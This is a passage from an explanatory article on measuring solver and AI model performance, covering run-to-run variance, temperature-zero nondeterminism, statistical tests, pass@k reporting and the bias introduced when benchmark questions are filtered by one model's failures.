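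Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small models with 20 random seeds each on three sets of mathematics problems: AIME'24 (30 problems), AMC'23 (40) and the larger MATH500. For the same model, scores varied between seeds by up to 15 percentage points on AIME'24 and up to 13 on AMC'23. The paper describes variation of this size as a standard deviation, but a later table gives standard deviations of 3 to 8 points for the same models on AIME'24, so the larger figures are probably ranges. Much of the instability on AIME'24 arises because each problem is worth 3.3 points.

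Variation this large can easily make a model look improved when it is not. The developers of OpenRS further trained one of DeepSeek's models to produce a group of new ones, and reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the comparison with several random seeds, they found no significant improvement. On AIME'24, the first OpenRS model scored 28.9% and the original DeepSeek model scored 28.7%.

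### Why temperature zero doesn't make results repeatable

At temperature zero, a model should give the same answer to the same prompt every time, but it often doesn't, again because of rounding. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run language models. It is accurate to only two or three significant digits, so the order of addition can change the result. In BF16, adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 together and then adding 1 gives about 1.008, but starting with 1 and adding them one at a time gives exactly 1, because each small number is rounded away.

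Such errors matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one of the paper's examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run of the same prompt, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The software picked the more probable word each time, so the two answers continued differently.

The order of the additions depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server processes together, as a batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the same prompt may produce different text when it is processed alone than in a batch, because the software chooses the order of the additions to suit the size of the calculation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) credits Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, with identifying this in 2025 as a main reason most public model services seem random to their users. On a shared service,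 the batch depends on what other customers send at that moment, which a tester cannot see or control.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much scores varied at temperature zero across 12 set-ups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the standard deviation was 9.15 points on AIME'24 and 1.04 on MATH500. Two models that don't write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on AIME'24. The text of the DeepSeek model's answers diverged at some point on more than 90% of MATH500 tasks, but on 2.2% when the model ran in FP32, a 32-bit number format.

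FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time, so several groups have looked for methods that need less of both. Yuan and colleagues store the model in 16 bits but calculate in 32, which takes 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps divergence below 3.4%. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared outputs in BF16 and another 16-bit format. When the top tokens were close in score, they recalculated just the final step in FP32. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points and added about 4% to the response time. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more, so the method is unlikely to help much on a busy server.

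It is less clear whether some hardware makes a model score higher or lower on average. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME'24, even after averaging over seeds. But if single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest of five ten-run averages would typically differ by more than 4 points by chance. When Yuan and colleagues used random sampling and averaged 64 runs, AIME'24 scores varied by less than 1 point across batch sizes and numbers of GPUs, so rounding seems mainly to add noise, at least in these settings.

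Prompt format can affect a model's score. Hochlehnert and colleagues gave models the same questions with a mathematics prompt in the model's own chat format, with the chat format alone, and with neither. Models trained to follow instructions did consistently worse without the chat format. Testing programs also differ in their prompts and in how they extract the answer. One model scored 22.2% with one program and 17.7% with another, though with only three seeds the difference could be partly due to chance.

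### How agent runs diverge

An agent's run can involve dozens of commands, each depending on what came before. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that require fixing reported problems in real software. They ran each model with two harnesses and at two temperatures, zero and the model's recommended setting, repeating each combination ten times for a total of 60,000 task attempts. Within each combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Temperature zero did not reduce the variation.

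Setting the temperature to zero did make the runs diverge later. For DeepSWE-preview in one of the harnesses, the first difference between two runs typically came at the 5th token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at zero. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of another model, Qwen3-32B, on a task from the web framework Django. At temperature zero, both began with the same 93 tokens. One continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run looked in a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed. The phrases where the runs diverged mean nearly the same thing, though later differences may have mattered more to the outcome.

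Results should vary more on longer tasks, since runs have more opportunities to diverge. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports the most variation on complex tasks that involve several applications and the least on simple operations. Difficulty may also contribute, because pass-or-fail results vary most when a model passes half the time and very little when the task is so easy that it almost always passes.

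### Which mechanisms are the same

Language models behave most like solvers at temperature zero. Both pick the highest-scoring candidate, rounding can decide between nearly equal candidates, and every later step builds on that choice. The two Django phrases also resemble the two relaxed warehouse plans, because the options in each pair look equally good at first but can have very different consequences.

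In both fields, total scores hide many changes on individual test problems. The table below compares the Gurobi experiment on bin packing with two of the agent experiments at the recommended temperature. The agent figures for five runs are estimated from ten runs.

| System | Solved in one run | Solved in all five runs | Solved in at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, bin packing | 385 to 390 instances | 376 instances | 400 instances |
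| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% of tasks | 49.1% | 76.2% |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% of tasks | 15.5% | 52.9% |

Of the instances that Gurobi solved at least once, it solved 94% every time. The equivalent figure is 64% for Devstral-2 and 29% for DeepSWE-preview. The agents were much less consistent, but one set of packing problems with a fixed time limit is hardly typical of all solver tests, and stronger models may be more consistent.

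Random seeds work differently in solvers and language models. Berthold notes that changing a solver's seed doesn't change its average performance, and fixing the seed on the same machine normally makes the run repeatable. Fixing a language model's seed doesn't guarantee the same text, because batching and hardware can still change how numbers are rounded. Turning off random sampling by setting the temperature to zero can also change how well the model performs. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

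Rewording a prompt and permuting the rows of an instance both leave the problem unchanged, but they affect results differently. Row order carries no information about the right answer and affects a solver mainly through ties and rounding. Koch and colleagues found that solving was only 4% faster with the original order than with the median permutation. A language model has learned from text in particular formats, so changing the format can make it better or worse on most tasks at once, and averaging over more seeds won't remove that effect.

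The consequences differ as well. An unlucky choice mainly costs a solver time, but it can cost a language model the right answer.

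## How many runs and test problems does a fair comparison need?

Before crediting a new solver or model with an improvement, a tester needs to know how much two results can differ when nothing has improved. Lodi and Tramontani measured this for CPLEX 12.5 by running it on 3,121 instances with one random seed and then with another. The solver took a different search path on 2,264 of them. With the second seed, it was at least 10% faster on 581 instances and at least 10% slower on 588, and its mean time over the whole set was the same with both seeds.

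The hardest group contained the 236 instances on which at least one run needed 1,000 seconds or more and at least one finished within the 10,000-second limit. Seed 2 was 8% slower on this group. Its wins and losses were again almost equal in number (101 and 100), so its losses must have been larger than its wins. Timeouts, which each counted as 10,000 seconds, probably account for much of the gap. Seed 2 timed out on 35 instances that seed 1 solved, while seed 1 timed out on 17 that seed 2 solved.

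Lodi and Tramontani conclude that even 3,000 instances are too few to distinguish a difference of about 1% from noise. In the hardest group, a change of about 10% may be noise. Smaller test sets are noisier, because the noise in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of instances. A set of 240 should be about 3.6 times as noisy as one of 3,121, which roughly fits the 4% gap that Berthold found between the best and worst of ten permutations of MIPLIB's 240 benchmark instances.

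Luck can also change which solver comes first. In Mittelmann's test with several seeds, Gurobi was faster than CPLEX with the default seed, but CPLEX was ahead by a quarter of a second when Mittelmann took the fastest of the five other seeds for each instance. Lodi and Tramontani warn readers not to treat these numbers as a ranking. (Tramontani worked on CPLEX at IBM.) Taking the fastest of five runs also favors inconsistent solvers, because if two solvers are equally fast on average, the one whose times vary more will usually have the faster best time.

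### How solver developers test a change

Gurobi tells its users never to draw a conclusion from a single run of each alternative. In its example, one small model took between 8.79 and 47.46 seconds depending on which of five seeds the solver used. The company recommends using as many seeds as is practical. CPLEX has a command that solves a model with 30 different seeds by default, according to IBM's *Evaluating variability*. In the sample log, 11 of the 30 runs found and proved an optimal solution, one of them in 0.14 seconds. The other 19 stopped after eight seconds without finding any solution.

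When developers test a new version of a solver, they usually combine many instances with a few seeds. For example, *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) compares SCIP 10.0 with SCIP 9.0 on 349 mixed-integer programs with three seeds each, and treats the result as 1,047 test cases. The new version was 2% faster on average. The paper reports no significance test for this difference, and by Lodi and Tramontani's standard, 2% on about 1,000 cases is close to the size of random variation. An instance that suits the new version will also often suit it under all three seeds, so these 1,047 cases are less informative than 1,047 different instances would be.

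Developers compare two solver versions instance by instance, because instances differ far more in difficulty than the versions differ in speed. Adegbindin and colleagues paired their runs by instance and seed. When both versions use the same seed, a code change that is irrelevant to an instance normally leaves the run unchanged, so the pair adds no noise. According to Berthold, the Xpress developers change the seeds after each release, presumably to avoid choosing features that happen to suit one set of seeds.

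Berthold recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing the run times of two solver versions. For each instance, the tester takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two times, then ranks the instances from the smallest change to the largest, ignoring direction. The tester then adds up the ranks of the speed-ups and the ranks of the slowdowns separately. If the versions are equally good, each sum should be near N(N+1)/4 for N instances, with a standard deviation of √(N(N+1)(2N+1)/24).

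Suppose a new version is faster on seven of ten instances, and its three slowdowns have ranks 1, 2 and 4. These ranks add up to 7, compared with an expected 27.5 and a standard deviation of 9.8. Chance alone would produce a sum this far from the expected value about 4% of the time. Because the test uses ranks, one instance that drops from two hours to two seconds can't decide the result by itself, as it might in an average.

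The McNemar test is for yes-or-no results, such as solved or unsolved. It ignores the instances on which both versions had the same result. If b is the number that only the first version solved and c the number that only the second solved, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

SCIP 10.0 solved 888 of the test cases and SCIP 9.0 solved 886. Both solved 855, so the new version alone solved 33 and the old one alone solved 31. The statistic is (33 − 31)² / 64 = 0.06, below the 3.84 it must exceed to be significant at the usual 5% level. Chance would produce a difference at least this large about 80% of the time, so the two extra solved cases are no evidence of progress.

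A statistically significant result can still be due to chance. For the two CPLEX seeds, the formula gives (35 − 17)² / 52 = 6.2, a value that chance alone would exceed in only about one of 80 comparisons. By this test, seed 1 would count as the better solver, although both runs used the same solver. (The counts 35 and 17 also appear in Lodi and Tramontani's results for a different experiment, so one of the pairs may be a misprint.) At the 5% level, a developer who tests a hundred useless changes can expect about five to look significant.

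### Why more runs can't replace more tasks

An AI score contains run noise, which is the variation between runs on the same tasks, and task noise, which comes from the choice of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates the two. For n independently chosen tasks with k runs each,

variance of the mean score = (B + W/k) / n

B is the variance in the model's chance of passing from task to task. W is the variance between runs of the same task, averaged over all tasks. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

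Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, and a model always solves 70% of them, never solves 10%, and solves the other 20% half the time. Its expected score is 80%. The variance between tasks is

B = 0.7 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.8)² = 0.11

Only the tasks with uncertain results contribute to W. A fifty-fifty result has a variance of 0.25, so W = 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The standard errors, in percentage points, are as follows.

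| What the score should describe | One run | Five runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability on tasks of this kind | 1.79 | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| Performance on these 500 tasks only | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0 |

If the 500 tasks represent a wider class, five runs reduce the standard error from 1.8 to 1.5 points. Further runs would barely reduce it, because they average out the noise between runs but not the noise from having only 500 tasks. A single run on 667 tasks would be as precise as five runs on 500 and use about a quarter of the computing. If only these 500 tasks matter, B drops out of the formula, and five runs reduce the standard error from 1.0 to 0.45 points.

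The second row is rarely the right choice. It suits cases where only the specific questions matter, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions. But a customer who reads a coding score usually wants to know how well the model will do on other code. Wang criticises the Terminal-Bench paper for reporting confidence intervals that include only run noise.

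Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 seems to use both kinds of standard error. The standard error of at most 2 points for Terminal-Bench 4.0 could include task noise only if the model had nearly the same chance of passing each of the 66 tasks, which is very unlikely. The 3.5 to 4.5 points for Terminal-Bench-Science are about what one would expect with task noise included. Someone who compared the two directly would think Terminal-Bench 4.0 was about twice as precise.

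Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make results steadier. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model answers each question either always correctly or always incorrectly. The noise between runs disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is no more precise, and averaging several runs no longer helps.

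### Comparing two models on the same tasks

When two models attempt the same tasks, the tester can cancel some of the task noise by subtracting one model's result from the other's on each task and calculating the standard error of the differences. Suppose a second model has the same mix of certain and uncertain tasks as the first, and the correlation between the two models' chances of passing each task is 0.8. With one run, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points if the tester treats the scores as unrelated and 1.7 if they are paired. With five runs, it falls to 2.2 without pairing and 1.1 with it. Repeated runs help more in a paired comparison because pairing has already removed much of the task noise.

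Wang found the same pattern in data on more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models score about 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, one typically needs the following lead over the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

| Method | Lead needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 8 |
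| Paired, averaged over many runs | 2 to 4 |

In paired comparisons, Wang typically found more run noise than task noise, so averaging several runs was well worth it. The measurements cover only tests with right and wrong answers, and Wang did not adjust for groups of related questions.

Wang also gives a rule of thumb for readers who have only the scores. With one run per task, the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. Chartography has 100 tasks, so at a score of 73% the standard error is about 4.4 points. Fable 5.2 led Gemini 4 Carbon on that test by 0.9 points. Several runs would reduce the standard error, but probably not enough to make such a small lead convincing.

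Miller recommends that technical reports include the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores. If developers published each task's results, outsiders could calculate these figures without running either model again. For single runs with pass-or-fail results, they could use the McNemar test, as solver developers do.

Readers of a leaderboard make many comparisons at once, so they have the same problem as a developer who tests a hundred code changes. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for these calculations, re-analyses a public comparison of several models. After correcting for the number of comparisons, it finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models are not significant.

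### Small test sets and related tasks

The usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that this approximation is poor for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated test results for models whose true accuracy they knew, and counted how often the interval contained it. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions the rate was lower.

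The method fails most obviously for scores near 0 or 100%. A model that answers all 20 questions correctly scores 100% with a margin of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Both put the lower limit for 20 out of 20 at about 84%. For comparing two models on the same small test, they recommend a Bayesian method that takes the pairing into account. These methods take almost no computation, so there is little reason not to use them. But at 100 questions the error they correct is modest, and much smaller than the error from leaving out task noise altogether.

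Related tasks can also make the error larger. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong at once, so its answers aren't all independent. When Miller adjusted for this using results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how much this matters for small benchmarks, using GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of the same school mathematics problem by changing details such as the numbers. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across selections of problems. With 100 problems from only ten templates, ten versions of each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary confidence interval was equally wide in both cases, but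 it contained the true score 99% of the time in the first and 51% in the second.

A formula from survey research explains most of the increase. If each source supplies m problems and the correlation between results on problems from the same source is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For GSM-Symbolic, ρ was about 0.74, so ten versions of a template multiply the variance by 7.7. By this formula, the 100 problems give about as much precision as 13 unrelated ones.

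The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. For a typical system, ρ was about 0.04. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of choosing them at random raised the standard deviation by about a quarter, so they gave about as much precision as 26 random tasks. Qiu could predict this increase closely from the published results of ten other systems, so a tester can often estimate the effect before paying for any runs.

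### Scores from the best of several runs

An AI developer can run a model several times on each task and count the task as solved if any run succeeds. Researchers call this score pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. The ordinary score, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The model in the 500-task example has a pass@1 of 80%. With five attempts per task, it would succeed at least once on 97% of the tasks it normally solves half the time, and its pass@5 would be 89.4%. It would solve only 70.6% of the tasks in all five attempts.

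A reader can't tell from the number alone whether 89.4% is a pass@1 or a pass@5. If a developer presented it as an ordinary score, the model would appear to have gained more than nine points when it hadn't changed. Bjarnason and colleagues found larger gaps between pass@1 and pass@5 in their experiments with coding agents, up to 24.9 points for Devstral-2 in one harness. They also note that papers too rarely state how many runs a pass@1 score is based on.

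Publishing the best of five complete runs also exaggerates the score, but by less. In the example, run noise has a standard deviation of one point, so the best of five total scores would be about 81.2% on average. That is still enough to create a false lead over a close rival.

Best-of-n scores can also hide differences in reliability. On an expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench*, Opus and Qwen each had a best score of 0.80 in three runs. But Qwen scored only 0.10 in another run, so a user who let it try once could easily have got almost nothing.

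Pass@k is useful only when someone can recognise the successful attempt. A solver that finishes has proved its answer, so a user who runs five seeds in parallel gets the best-of-five time but needs five times the hardware. The actual benefit may be smaller than the calculated one. Adegbindin and colleagues, for example, left out start-up delays and competition for hardware when they estimated the gain from running four seeds at once. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can similarly select a working program from five attempts. Someone who asks for legal advice five times and gets five different answers has no such check, so pass@1 is the relevant score.

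### What repeated runs cost

Smaller differences between agents take many more runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the number of runs needed for SWE-bench Verified, using the standard deviation of 1.5 points that was typical between runs in their data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement at the 5% significance level, a tester needs to run the whole benchmark about nine times for each agent. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs, so detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36, while detecting a 10-point improvement may take only one.

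These numbers account only for run noise on the same 500 tasks. In the earlier example with two models, the paired difference would still have a standard error of 0.9 points after unlimited runs. A 1-point lead on those tasks could be real and still be weak evidence of which model is better at similar tasks. At the other extreme, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports 52 runs per pairing on a single coding task. Those runs show in detail how results vary on that task, but not whether the ranking would hold on another one.

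For very small tests, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running at least ten seeds and reporting the mean and standard deviation. Ten runs of AIME'24 take only 300 attempts. Agent benchmarks cost much more. The 60,000 attempts by Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 each. At that rate, 36 runs of the full 500-task benchmark would use 7.7 billion tokens for each agent. If each task cost $26.54, the average that Artificial Analysis reported for Fable 5.2, one full run would cost about $13,000, nine runs about $119,000, and 36 runs about $478,000.

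A frontier developer can afford nine such runs for a major launch, but many universities can't. Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the expense necessary because a wrong conclusion can cost more later. Their argument is reasonable when the comparison will decide which model a company buys, but less so for a 1-point difference that wouldn't affect anyone's choice.

By the variance formula, a fixed number of attempts gives a more precise result when we try more tasks once each than when we repeat the same tasks. But new tasks can be expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite a set of 510 annotated contracts that cost an estimated total of about $2 million, or roughly $3,900 per contract. At Fable 5.2's price, $3,900 would pay for almost 150 attempts at an existing task. So repeating runs is often the cheaper way to gain some precision, until task noise makes up most of the variance.

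## What goes wrong when hard problems are chosen by one system's failures?

Because runs are expensive, testers prefer to spend them on hard problems. A problem that every system solves easily doesn't help rank the systems. One way to find hard problems is to run a single system on a large collection and keep the ones it does badly on. But this puts that system at a disadvantage in any later comparison on the chosen problems.

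The disadvantage arises because bad results are partly due to bad luck. SCIP, for example, solved the instance enlight13 in most of its runs but timed out in the others. A tester who saw one of the timeouts would call the instance hard. If SCIP were run again, it would probably finish, and so would another solver that is no better than SCIP. Instances on which SCIP had a lucky run never enter the set of hard instances. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, because the result after an extreme one is usually closer to the average.

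### Two experiments with CPLEX

Matteo Fischetti and Michele Monaci demonstrated the effect with a change that made no mathematical difference. According to Lodi and Tramontani, the pair chose, from two public libraries, 38 instances on which CPLEX 12.2 had needed more than 10,000 nodes and more than 100 seconds. To each instance they added a constraint requiring the sum of the variables to be at least −1. None of the variables could be negative, so the constraint ruled out no solutions.

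Fischetti and Monaci made nine versions of each instance, each with the variables of the new constraint in a different random order, and ran CPLEX on them all. Relative to the original instances, the mean times ranged from 0.75 to 1.09. Eight of the nine versions were faster, and the nine took about 15% less time on average.

The constraint's one effect came from its place at the top of the file, which changed the order in which CPLEX loaded the variables and therefore how it broke ties. This changed the solving times. Nearly all of them improved because Fischetti and Monaci had picked instances on which CPLEX was slow with the original files, so almost any change gave it a chance of better luck.

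More runs of the new version would not have exposed the problem, because all nine comparisons used the same unlucky baseline. If each version had an even chance of being faster, the new one would win at least eight of nine comparisons only about 2% of the time, so such a result looks like good evidence for the useless constraint. To discover the mistake, a tester would also have to rerun the original instances with new seeds.

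In the second experiment, Lodi and Tramontani switched off zero-half cuts, a useful feature of CPLEX 12.5. The solver derives these extra constraints by adding up existing ones, halving the result and rounding. Suppose x, y and z are yes-or-no decisions, and no two of them can both be "yes". Adding the constraints x + y ≤ 1, y + z ≤ 1 and x + z ≤ 1 and halving the sum gives x + y + z ≤ 1.5. The total must be a whole number, so it can be at most 1. This tightens the relaxation by excluding the fractional plan in which all three equal one half.

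Over all 3,136 instances, CPLEX was 3% slower without zero-half cuts. Lodi and Tramontani then looked at the harder instances separately, leaving out those that neither version solved. They defined "harder" in two ways, first by the time of whichever version was slower and then by the default version's time alone. The table shows the mean time without the cuts relative to the time with them.

| Instances that took at least | Judged by the slower version | Judged by the default version alone |
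|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| 10 seconds | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| 100 seconds | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 seconds | 1.23 | 0.82 |

The same CPLEX runs seem to show that removing cuts makes the solver either 23% slower or 18% faster on the hardest instances, depending on how those instances are chosen. The slowdown appears among the 243 instances on which at least one version took at least 1,000 seconds or timed out, and the speedup among the 207 on which the default version did. The second group leaves out 36 instances that only the default version solved in less than 1,000 seconds. The version without cuts was at least 10% slower on 35 of these, while all 69 instances on which it was at least 10% faster remain. Choosing instances by the default version alone therefore keeps the cases where that version did badly and drops many where it did well. A careful reader might have become suspicious,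 because even in the second group the version without cuts timed out more often, on 25 instances against 17 for the default version.

Lodi and Tramontani therefore recommend defining difficulty by all the solvers in the comparison. An instance counts as hard if any of them found it hard. Bad luck for either of two equally good solvers can then put an instance in the hard set, so both have the same chance of looking better. Berthold likewise tells testers never to separate easy from hard instances by one baseline setting. Testers should also explain why they excluded instances and how many.

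### Questions that current models fail

Makers of AI benchmarks often deliberately choose questions that models fail. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), nearly 1,000 experts wrote academic questions and tested them on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. They also tested questions without images on two more OpenAI models. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if at most one model got it right. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that passed and went to human reviewers. The public benchmark has 2,500 questions.

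When Phan and colleagues ran the filtering models on the finished benchmark, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The scores were above zero even though all of the models had failed the exact-answer questions, about three quarters of the benchmark, during filtering. Phan and colleagues attribute this to random variation between runs, and warn that small gains near zero are weak evidence of progress.

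The same selection makes it hard to compare the filtering models with others. DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in the filtering, scored 8.5% on the questions without images. That is half a point above o1's score on the full set, but o1 was used to filter the questions. A chart of progress that starts with the filtering models starts too low, so it overstates the next generation's improvement.

A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose models A and B each answer 60% of 1,000 candidate questions correctly on average:

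- Both always answer 400 correctly and always fail 200.
- Each has an even, independent chance on another 200.
- Only A can answer 100, and only B can answer a different 100.

If the benchmark maker keeps only the questions that A fails in one run, 400 remain: 200 that neither system can answer, 100 that only B can answer, and about 100 on which A was unlucky. On a new run, A gets about 50 of the 400 right and B gets 150. The table gives the expected scores under this rule and several others.

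| Questions kept | Number | A, new run | B, new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 60% | 60% |
| Those A failed in one run | 400 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Those A failed in all of four runs | about 312 | 2% | 34% |
| Those both failed in one run each | 250 | 10% | 10% |
| Those at least one of them failed | 550 | 32% | 32% |

Two things hurt A in the second row. The first is bad luck, which a new run removes. A's score was zero by construction, and the new run raises it to 12.5%. The second is that the test includes all of A's particular weaknesses and none of B's, which new runs can't correct. Filtering on four runs instead of one widens the gap between the models, because it removes most of the questions A failed only through bad luck and keeps all of its real weaknesses.

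### Measurements of the penalty

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) measured how much of a model's failure on questions selected because it got them wrong was due to luck. People wrote questions about short passages, and a question entered the test only if a particular model got it wrong. The researchers did this separately with BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, then retrained each model on the same data, changing only the random seed. The original models scored zero on their own sets by design, while the retrained ones gave exactly the right answer to between 10.7% and 19.7% of the questions, with BERT gaining the most.

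Each model also seemed to have its own weaknesses. After further training on all the collected questions, RoBERTa beat BERT by 55.1% to 52.1% on the questions chosen by BERT's failures, but BERT led by 43.0% to 41.6% on those chosen by RoBERTa's failures. The differences are small, but each score is an average over ten training runs, so the reversal is probably not just noise.

The most thorough study is *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). It applied a filtering method called AFLite to four language tests, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter. The filtering model first turns every question into a list of numbers. AFLite then trains many simple classifiers on these numbers, removes the questions that most of them get right, and repeats the process until few such questions remain.

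All but the weakest models fell several places in the ranking when they had served as the filter, and none rose. Luck in a single run can't explain this, since Phang and colleagues trained the ranked models separately from the copies used for filtering. Both copies of each model came from the same base model and presumably shared its weaknesses. RoBERTa scored well below chance on parts of another test that people had written specifically to fool it, while most other models scored close to chance.

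Filtering also made the ranking less stable. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, while guessing gives about 33%. With the scores so close together, a few answers could change the order.

These models were small by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and needed training for each test, so the size of the penalty may be different for frontier models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese-language test of medical safety, found little sign of a similar bias. It keeps harmful questions that models from at least two of five families refused to answer. Refusing is the right response, so any bias from this selection should favour those five families. Only two of them had raised scores compared with three models from outside, and the paper attributes this to real differences in safety.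 However, three models are few for such a comparison, and requiring agreement between two families probably weakened the bias.

### Is filtering worth it?

Benchmark makers have a good reason to filter out tasks that current models can solve. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) began with 599 tasks, on which frontier models scored so high that the test could hardly distinguish them. Running hundreds of easy tasks for every new model would cost a lot and add little information. Filtering penalizes the models used to select the tasks, but this matters less once newer models replace them, which happens quickly. Two later models can be compared fairly unless one has inherited a filtering model's weaknesses.

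How long a filtered benchmark stays hard depends on the strength of the model used to filter it. In *Beat the AI*, RoBERTa eventually reached 58.2% on questions that the much weaker BiDAF had answered incorrectly, not far below the human score of 62.6%.

A more lasting problem is that filtering raises the share of faulty questions. If the official answer is wrong, a good model will fail the question every time. If 2% of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong official answer, and a model correctly answers 90% of the others, it fails the 20 faulty questions and 98 sound ones. The share of faulty questions then rises from 2% to 17%. Human review should catch some of them, but Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. After later corrections, they estimated that experts still disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. *The Answer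 Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 of the benchmark's physics questions and found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible official answer.

Adding more filtering models doesn't remove questions with wrong answer keys, since all the models fail them. In experiments by Phang and colleagues, stronger filters left more questions whose answers human annotators had disagreed on.

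Filtering with more models makes a test fairer. MIPLIB's organisers used eight solvers to avoid favouring any of them, and *APEX-Accounting* used three models from different companies. It also selected whole groups of tasks by their average score, which should be less affected by chance failures than choosing single tasks by single failures. But as the fourth row of the example suggests, using more models makes the test fair only among the models used for filtering. An equally good newcomer still has an advantage, because nobody removed the questions it can answer.

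For this reason, Phang and colleagues advise against using the filtering models to measure how hard a filtered test is. The simplest remedy is to leave these models out of the ranking, or at least mark them. If their scores must appear, they should come from new runs. Leaving them out is awkward at launch, when they are usually the models readers most want to compare, but the omission matters less after a few months.

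Another option is to filter with a system that nobody intends to rank. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) applied AFLite to TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, using a separate model that only converts text into numbers. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 before and after filtering. However, such a filter mainly finds questions whose answers are easy to guess from their wording, and it can't identify the problems that are hard for a frontier model.

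The amount of filtering also matters. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), a set of ten research problems in mathematics, the organisers tested the candidate problems on several frontier models, which solved none of the ten they kept. They dropped only two problems at that stage, and chose the final ten for balance across fields, places and difficulty. Because they rejected so few, chance failures by the models could have had little influence on the selection.

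The solver rule is harder to apply to AI benchmarks, because a benchmark maker can't include models that don't exist yet. Lodi and Tramontani could judge difficulty by both versions of CPLEX because they had results for both on the whole collection. MathArena, the mathematics testing platform described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), comes closer to this rule than most AI benchmarks. Its Apex set contains 12 competition problems that every tested model failed, and a separate shortlist has 48 that at least one of them failed, as in the last row of the example. But problems that all the tested models solved are in neither set, even if a later model would fail them. Benchmark makers could keep a random sample of the questions they reject and run new models on those too, to check whether a lead on the hard questions also holds on the rest.

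## How should many results be combined into one number?

Running five solvers on 240 instances produces 1,200 run times, and a reader who wants to know which solver is fastest needs a summary. Testers usually give an average for each solver, but different kinds of average can rank the same solvers in different orders, even if every run time is correct.

### Three kinds of mean

Suppose solvers A and B have the following run times, in seconds, on three instances.

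| | Solver A | Solver B |
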